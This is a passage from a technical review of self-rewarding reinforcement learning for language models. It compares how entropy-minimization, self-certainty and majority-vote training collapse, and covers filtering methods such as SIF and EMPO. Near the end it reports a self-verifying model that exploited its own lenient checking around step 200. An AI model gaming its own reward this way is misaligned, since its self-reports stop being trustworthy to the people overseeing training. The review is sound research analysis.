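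Two runs aren't enough to establish a threshold, which would also depend on whether divergence is measured per response or per token. He et al. give a formula for the divergence over whole responses, but 0.057 nats is probably an average per token. If a model goes from giving a particular answer in 40% of its responses to giving it every time, the divergence over whole responses must be at least log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. The model trained on 32 questions had become nearly unanimous, so a total of 0.057 would be possible only if it had been almost unanimous from the beginning. A comparison between studies would need to state which measure it uses.

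Another option is the share of the starting entropy that remains, which most training programs already record. Jin and colleagues estimate this entropy by average token surprisal, which they report as 1.05 nats early in training. In the run with the probability-disparity reward, about 0.76 to 0.80 remained around step 50 and about 0.13 at step 105. If entropy fell similarly under the entropy rewards, accuracy peaked while most of it remained. But in the one-shot run, accuracy peaked when the loss was already low.

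This would also suggest that the sequence-level reward does harm at an earlier stage, but the entropy values aren't fully comparable. Jin and colleagues sampled their training responses at a temperature of 1, while Gao and colleagues used 0.5. A lower temperature makes the model choose likely tokens more often, so its text can be more predictable even before training. The values also come from different tasks, and response length changed greatly during the programming runs.

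KL divergence detects changes that entropy misses. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and training swaps them. The entropy stays the same, while the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.34 nats. KL divergence also rose sharply in the majority-vote collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, even though the collapsed model's text was nearly random and so high in entropy. But KL divergence doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones, because training with correct answers also moves a model away from its starting point.

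The two measures would therefore be most useful alongside accuracy on separate questions. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same questions with EM-FT and EM-RL, continue well past both accuracy peaks, and repeat each run with several seeds. If the token-level loss is more damaging, the model trained with it should start losing accuracy at a smaller KL divergence as well as after fewer steps.

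The table lists the available timings. A peak is the point of highest reported accuracy, and a stopping point is where the researchers ended training without showing a later decline.

| Variant | Starting model | Learning rate | Peak or stopping point | Sign of collapse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level loss, one question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Peak near step 10 | Score declines while the loss keeps falling | Gao and colleagues |
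| Token-level loss, many questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Apparently 10⁻⁶ | Stopped at step 40 | None reported | Agarwal and colleagues |
| EM-RL, summed entropy rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10⁻⁶ | Stopped at step 100 | None reported | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Token-entropy reward, programming | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10⁻⁶ | Peak at step 30 | Responses more than 85% shorter by step 100 | Jin and colleagues |
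| Trajectory-entropy reward, programming | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10⁻⁶ | Peak at step 50 | Responses more than 85% shorter by step 100 | Jin and colleagues |
| Self-certainty, programming | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10⁻⁶ | Peak not dated | Under 1,000 tokens by step 90; accuracy of 9.3% by step 200 | Jin and colleagues |
| Token- and trajectory-entropy rewards, mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 10⁻⁶ | Peak not dated | Repetition within about 250 steps | He and colleagues |
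| Self-certainty, mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 10⁻⁶ | Peak not dated | Slow decline, no collapse within about 250 steps | He and colleagues |
| Majority vote, most stable settings | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 10⁻⁶ | Peak not dated | Collapse around step 1,000 | He and colleagues |
| EM-INF | Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 instruction-tuned models | No weight updates | No training steps | Not measured by position in the response | Agarwal and colleagues |

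## What delays collapse, and whether a model recovers

### The number of training questions

A model can train on a few dozen questions for hundreds of steps without collapsing, while the same procedure causes collapse on a larger set. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports majority-vote runs on sets of up to 16,384 problems, including the runs on 32 and 512 problems described earlier. All the runs had the same number of steps, so the model made 600 passes over the smallest set and little more than one over the largest. The runs on 32 and 128 problems stayed stable, while those on 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 also caused no collapse, and it improved accuracy both on those problems and on AIME 2024.

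He et al. suggest that a small training set lets the model overfit a few problems without changing its general behaviour. Their evidence is that the KL divergence from the starting model was about half as large with 32 problems as with 512. However, they measured it on the training questions, where overfitting would produce a large change. Testing the idea would also require measuring divergence on other questions, where the change would be small if the overfitting were confined to the training set.

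Another explanation is that the majority-voting reward stops producing updates on a question once all the rollouts agree. A model that sees 32 problems 600 times each soon gives the same answer in every rollout for nearly all of them, and the updates fade. With 512 problems, it sees each one only about 37 times, so its rollouts disagree for longer and the weights keep changing.

If this is right, a small data set should offer less protection under objectives whose training signal doesn't shut off on its own. Performance under one-shot entropy minimization does start to decline after about ten steps, although its learning rate was 20 times higher. When Jin and colleagues trained on only 279 programming problems, performance still declined under all four certainty rewards, but more slowly than on the full data set. With self-certainty as the reward, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems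 fell from 16% to 10%, while with token entropy it stayed at about 14%. But 279 lies between the stable and unstable data set sizes in the mathematics runs, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the data.

### The starting model

Some models take much longer to collapse than others under identical training. He et al. use a model's Model Collapse Step to predict how much it would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers. They measured this step for seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, then trained each for one pass through about 17,000 problems with correct answers and recorded its gain on AIME 2024. Models that collapsed later generally gained more.

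To reduce the compute the test needed, they cut the mini-batch to one question, which made the models collapse sooner but did not change the ranking much. The seven models then collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. They estimate that the whole test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the seven full training runs. They assumed 7,000 tokens per response for both figures, so the actual reduction depends on how long the responses were.

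They also tried predicting the gain from the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 in the untrained model, which worked less well. Still, there were only seven models, and three collapsed by step 22 while the other four collapsed at step 112 or later. A strong correlation could come mostly from the gap between these two groups, and in that case it wouldn't show that the test can rank two similar models.

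The outcome depends on more than the starting model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was the stable model in the Qwen pair described earlier, which was trained on mathematics with majority voting, but its responses collapsed when Jin and colleagues trained it on programming with certainty rewards. The reward may explain the difference, because an averaged certainty reward encourages a model to drop uncertain reasoning, while majority voting depends only on the final answer and does little to encourage this. The model may also be more reliable on mathematics than on programming. Training it on mathematics with a certainty reward would help separate these explanations.

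Qwen3-4B is the main exception in the programming study. When trained with self-certainty, it gained an early advantage over GRPO and kept it until the run ended at step 105. The two methods were almost equal on a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, at 26.3% and 26.5%, and self-certainty was slightly behind on AIME 2024, at 62.9% against 64.7%. Jin and colleagues attribute the result to the model's greater capacity. But Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is larger and deteriorated much like the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so Qwen3-4B's existing abilities seem a better explanation than its size.

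The smallest model kept little of its gains from certainty rewards, as a control with random rewards shows. After training with a limit of 16,000 tokens, it scored 14.5% on LiveCodeBench v5 with the best certainty reward, 15.2% with random rewards, and 18.5% with GRPO using test cases. On AIME 2024, the model trained on random rewards beat all four models trained on certainty.

### Rollouts, temperature, KL penalty and repeated updates

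Jin and colleagues also varied four settings, one at a time. The defaults were 16 rollouts per question, a temperature of 1.0, no KL penalty and one pass over each batch of rollouts. Each cell below gives the peak accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5, then the final accuracy, both in percent, with the final step in brackets where they report it.

| Setting | Self-certainty | Token entropy | Trajectory entropy | Probability disparity |
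|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 15.2, 9.3 (200) | 16.6, 13.9 (160) | 15.1, 13.9 (170) | 15.0, 13.3 (150) |
| 12 rollouts | Not given, 14.2 (70) | 15.4, 12.9 | 15.1, 12.5 | 15.8, 12.5 |
| 8 rollouts | Not given, 14.6 (80) | 14.9, 13.1 | 15.6, 14.1 | 15.6, 13.4 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 15.1, 12.8 (100) | 15.9, 12.8 | 15.2, 12.9 | 15.6, 13.4 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 15.8, 11.0 | 15.2, 11.7 | 15.6, 12.1 | 15.6, 11.8 |
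| KL penalty of 0.005 | 15.0, 13.0 (80) | 16.0, 12.7 | 15.3, 14.2 | 15.9, 14.1 |
| Three passes | 14.8, 9.2 (103) | 15.8, 8.3 | 15.0, 13.2 (103) | 15.3, 14.2 (79) |

The runs ended at different steps, which makes their final scores hard to compare. With self-certainty, for example, the KL penalty appears to preserve 3.7 points, but the run with the penalty stopped at step 80, while the default run continued to step 200. The default run had peaked around step 50, so much of the difference could come from the extra 120 steps.

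Using fewer rollouts probably slows the decline. In the self-certainty runs with 8 and 12 rollouts, responses still averaged about 3,000 tokens at steps 70 to 80, while with 16 they were under 1,000 by step 90. He and colleagues also found that collapse came earlier with 32 rollouts under majority voting. A larger group averages out more of the sampling noise, so successive updates may push the model more consistently in the same direction.

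A higher sampling temperature didn't protect the model. Under all four rewards, the final score was 0.8 to 1.8 points lower at a temperature of 1.2 than at 0.8, although some of these runs may also have lasted longer. Jin and colleagues still recommend a high temperature for brief early training, but the peak scores offer little support for this. The peak was higher at 1.2 under two of the rewards, lower under token entropy and the same under probability disparity.

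With the KL penalty, final accuracy was higher than in the default run under trajectory entropy and probability disparity but lower under token entropy. Jin and colleagues credit the penalty with keeping responses from growing to the maximum length, since these runs ended with responses of 1,000 to 1,500 tokens. But responses in the default runs were probably also short at step 100 before they grew, so the penalized runs may simply have stopped earlier. Average token surprisal is better evidence for the penalty. Under probability disparity, it ended at 0.318 nats with the penalty, whereas it was already between 0.10 and 0.21 nats at step 100 of the main runs. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the penalty also slowed the loss of entropy but didn't substantially improve final accuracy.

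With three passes over each batch, accuracy peaked at step 20 under every reward, instead of between steps 30 and 50. Each step then contained six weight updates instead of two, so the peaks came after 120 updates, compared with 60 to 100 by default. GRPO with test cases benefited from three passes, reaching 17.8% at step 90 with a changed clipping limit. Repeated updates speed up whatever change the reward encourages, and aren't harmful in themselves.

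### Filtering responses

Another approach is to leave doubtful responses out of the update. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* compares several ways of doing this in training runs of 115 steps on 7,420 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem and a KL penalty of 0.005. Without filtering, the validation score of Qwen3-1.7B trained on average self-certainty fell from 73.43% at step 30 to 0% at step 80, while its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5.

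In one example, a model at the end of self-certainty training had to find the divisors of 284. It computed 284 ÷ 2 = 142 but left 142 out of its list, then checked the incomplete list several times. Its response was longer than the correct one from its best checkpoint and had higher average self-certainty.

The researchers first tried two simple changes on Qwen3-1.7B. One discarded a random share of the responses. The other replaced the continuous reward with 1 for the two most self-certain responses in each group and 0 for the other six. The table shows validation accuracy in percent, from one run per setting.

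| Change | Peak | Step 60 | Step 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard 10% at random | 73.11 | 15.67 | 0.00 |
| Discard 20% at random | 72.80 | 33.78 | 3.12 |
| Discard 40% at random | 72.74 | 39.19 | 15.14 |
| Reward the top two | 75.89 | 64.69 | 6.14 |

Discarding more responses slowed the decline, as did using fewer rollouts. Rewarding the top two responses gave the best peak and lasted longest before it also failed. This method always rewards two responses, even when all eight are wrong.

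The method they propose, SIF, makes it harder to win. It works as follows:

1. It computes self-certainty at every token of a response and sorts the values from highest to lowest.
2. It averages the values in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread evenly from the top of the sorted list to the bottom.
3. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 if it doesn't.
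5. Responses under 550 tokens don't take part, and a question produces no update if all its remaining responses earn the same reward.

A large lead in a few windows is therefore not enough for a response to win. An earlier experiment by the same group motivated this design. Rewarding only the most certain tenth of tokens produced fast gains followed by a steep decline, while rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the improvement and ended near 60%.

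SIF largely kept its gains to the end of training. The table gives average accuracy over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. Results are for the checkpoint with the best validation score unless the table specifies the final checkpoint.

| Starting model | Untrained | Self-certainty, best | SIF, best | SIF, final | GRPO with answers, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.68 | 24.91 | 26.89 | 26.17 | 27.55 |
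| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.02 | 34.48 | 39.09 | 39.19 | 36.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.18 | 43.46 | 46.61 | 45.29 | 43.81 |

But there are signs of a slower decline. Accuracy on SIF's training batches fell from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end. The responses that passed the filter were 4.7 points more accurate than the full batch early in training but only 2.2 points more accurate at the end, so the filter was becoming less useful. The learning rate also shrank over the run, which limits how far a model can drift in the last steps, though this didn't prevent collapse in the models trained on average self-certainty.

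It isn't clear which part of SIF prevents collapse. If eight eligible responses form a clear ranking, the first beats seven others and the second beats six, so SIF rewards exactly the top two. The version without windows ranks responses by average self-certainty and has no minimum length, so it is the same as the top-two reward, apart from ties. In a 40-step test, that version averaged 46.75% over five benchmarks, close to the full method's 47.24%. But in the longer run, the top-two reward didn't fail badly until after step 70, so the 40-step test was too short to show what the windows and the minimum length contribute to stability.

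A separate comparison suggests that the minimum length helps limit the drop in accuracy. With average self-certainty as the reward, accuracy fell 7.0 points from its peak to the end of training. Excluding responses under 550 tokens reduced the fall to 4.0 points, while randomly discarding as many responses as SIF did reduced it only to 5.8. With full SIF, the fall was 0.7 points. Running the top-two reward for all 115 steps with the same minimum length would show how much the windows contribute.

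### Filtering questions

EMPO, the semantic-entropy method from *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, filters questions instead of responses. It trains only on questions whose semantic entropy falls between a lower and an upper threshold. The upper threshold removes questions on which the model is mostly guessing, and the lower one removes those on which its answers already agree. For seven answers, the semantic entropy is zero if all are identical, 0.41 nats if they split six to one, and 1.95 nats if all are different.

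The lower threshold excludes the questions on which majority voting penalizes minority answers most. When seven of eight rollouts agree, the eighth gets a large negative score, which lowers the probability of what may be the only correct answer. With a lower threshold of, say, 0.5 nats, EMPO would skip the question and not penalize that answer.

EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with correct answers. The published curves show semantic entropy falling and training accuracy rising without a later collapse, even though EMPO uses no KL penalty. EMPO trained on 20,000 questions and took most of its settings from a GRPO run that made three passes through them. In Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote experiment, the same starting model peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, less than one pass through their data.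 EMPO's thresholds may not explain this difference, because the majority-vote run also used 32 rollouts per question and EMPO used seven. EMPO's main experiments don't include a run without the thresholds.

The thresholds didn't preserve all of the model's variety. On two mathematics benchmarks, EMPO had a higher pass@k than the untrained model at 16 or 32 attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the untrained model matched it and sometimes did better. GRPO with correct answers showed the same pattern.

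### Stopping without an answer key

The simplest protection is to stop training before performance declines, but finding the peak normally requires correct answers to check against. He et al. mention early stopping based on short diagnostic runs but do not test it. A training program can measure entropy, response length and agreement between rollouts without labels, so it could stop when one of them crosses a threshold.

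The threshold is hard to choose because one that suited one run would fail in another. Qwen3-1.7B was near its best under self-certainty when its entropy was only 0.096 nats. In the programming run with probability disparity, accuracy peaked around step 40, and average token surprisal was still 0.76 to 0.80 nats at step 50. The self-certainty, variance and entropy thresholds tested alongside SIF came from a preliminary run in which the researchers could see accuracy starting to fall, so these thresholds also depended on labels.

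Stopping after a fixed number of steps avoids this problem if the method is stable enough. In the SIF experiments, two 1.5-billion-parameter models trained directly on unlabelled benchmark questions and stopped at step 80 regardless of accuracy. Both models finished above their starting scores on all seven benchmarks, for both pass@1 and pass@8, but some gains had shrunk by step 80. On JEEBench, a test of engineering entrance questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 12.1% to 17.3% by step 30, then fell to 15.5% by step 80.

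Shafayat and colleagues saw a sudden rise in agreement when accuracy was already falling. The warning came late, but an engineer who saved checkpoints regularly could still use it by returning to a model from before the rise.

### Resuming with correct answers

If nobody saved an earlier checkpoint, further training might repair the damage. Jin and colleagues took models at different stages of certainty training and trained each for 40 more steps using GRPO with test cases. The table shows the models' accuracy afterwards on LiveCodeBench v5, in percent. GRPO from scratch reached 15.4%.

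| Reward used before GRPO | Resumed from step 50 | Resumed from step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| Token entropy | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Probability disparity | 14.6 | 14.2 |
| Trajectory entropy | 14.3 | 13.9, then down to 12.9 |

Jin and colleagues conclude in the main text that GRPO can't recover the performance lost by step 105 under any of the four rewards. The self-certainty results are consistent with this, since even the model from step 80 reached only 12.5%. But the conclusion doesn't match the results for token entropy or probability disparity. The early and late checkpoints for those rewards differ by 0.3 and 0.4 points, well within the sampling error of about 1.1 points, and the models resumed from step 105 were still improving. Jin and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the late token-entropy model reached nearly the same performance as the early one.

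They attribute failed recovery to low entropy, because GRPO learns by comparing different responses and a nearly certain model produces few of them. This may explain the trajectory-entropy model, whose average surprisal had fallen to 0.08 nats. It doesn't explain why the self-certainty model did so much worse than the token-entropy model, since their values were nearly the same, at 0.14 and 0.13 nats.

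One possible reason is that self-certainty, which weights all tokens equally, keeps lowering the probabilities of tokens that are already unlikely. Entropy barely changes when such a token's probability falls from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million. But that drop matters a lot for GRPO, which can only reinforce tokens that the model sometimes samples. Comparing the probabilities of useful but unlikely tokens in the two models would test this explanation.

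Jin and colleagues don't report pass@k for the resumed models, so we also don't know whether the lost variety returned along with accuracy. The results don't show that certainty training is a useful warm-up either. After 40 steps of training with test cases, the models resumed from step 50 came close to GRPO from scratch, but they need to be compared with GRPO from scratch after the same 40 steps, which might have done as well.

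There is less evidence on the reverse order, entropy minimization after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, gained slightly from EM-INF in the mathematics tests described earlier, but EM-INF is applied during decoding, so those tests can't reveal lasting damage. A token-level loss could do more harm. Gao and colleagues found that it shifts a model's logits in the opposite direction from reinforcement learning, so it could partly reverse any improvement that depended on the shift from reinforcement learning.

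### Whether collapse is inevitable

He et al. argue that collapse is a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem. They tuned temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts across five rewards, and found that nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, as did their most stable combination. They conclude that the starting model, rather than engineering choices, determines when collapse happens.

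Their experiments contradict the claim about timing. Changing the mini-batch size and other settings moved collapse from within 20 steps to about 1,000, a far larger range than the 14 to 195 steps across their seven starting models. Even if part of that range reflects the number of updates per step, someone planning a training run can choose that number.

Whether collapse is inevitable is harder to settle, because a run that ends well might have collapsed with more training. SIF's learning rate times its number of updates was at most about a third of the value at which the most stable majority-vote run collapsed. SIF clearly outlasted average self-certainty under the same settings, but nobody has shown that it would survive ten times as much training. Nobody has shown this for EMPO or Qwen3-4B either.

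The theory doesn't show that collapse is inevitable either, since the sharpening theorem doesn't predict that accuracy will fall below its starting value. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* constructs an example in which accuracy does fall towards zero. A model begins its response with one of three tokens, B, C or W, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and only C leads to a right answer. The text after W is the most predictable and the text after B the least, so self-certainty is highest for W and lowest for B. Training first moves probability away from B, and the chance of a right answer rises to 0.52. Probability then shifts to W, and the chance of a right answer falls towards zero while average self-certainty keeps rising.

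This proves that collapse can happen even when every update is small. But here it requires a rare wrong response, W, to have a more predictable continuation than the right one, C. If C had the most predictable continuation, the same training would make the model always right. A filter that flagged W as unreliable, or stopped training on the question in time, would also prevent the collapse.

He et al. claim both that a model can't learn much from its own confidence that it doesn't already know, and that its accuracy must eventually fall. These claims need different evidence. The gains from a single question and the pass@k results support the first, and filtering seems unlikely to remove that limit. The second is well supported for certainty rewards applied to every response on a large data set, where the objective keeps pushing the model toward certainty. It is much weaker for methods that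 stop updating on a question once its answers agree or no response clearly wins.

Their alternative is to have the model check its answers instead of rewarding its confidence. They trained two small Qwen models on 4,000 arithmetic puzzles, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target and then judges whether its expression is correct. Agreement between these judgements and the truth dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own leniency, but then recovered and stayed above 0.5 while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, but its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. Checking arithmetic is much easier than finding the right expression, and a model may not have the same advantage when it judges its own mathematical proofs or long programs.
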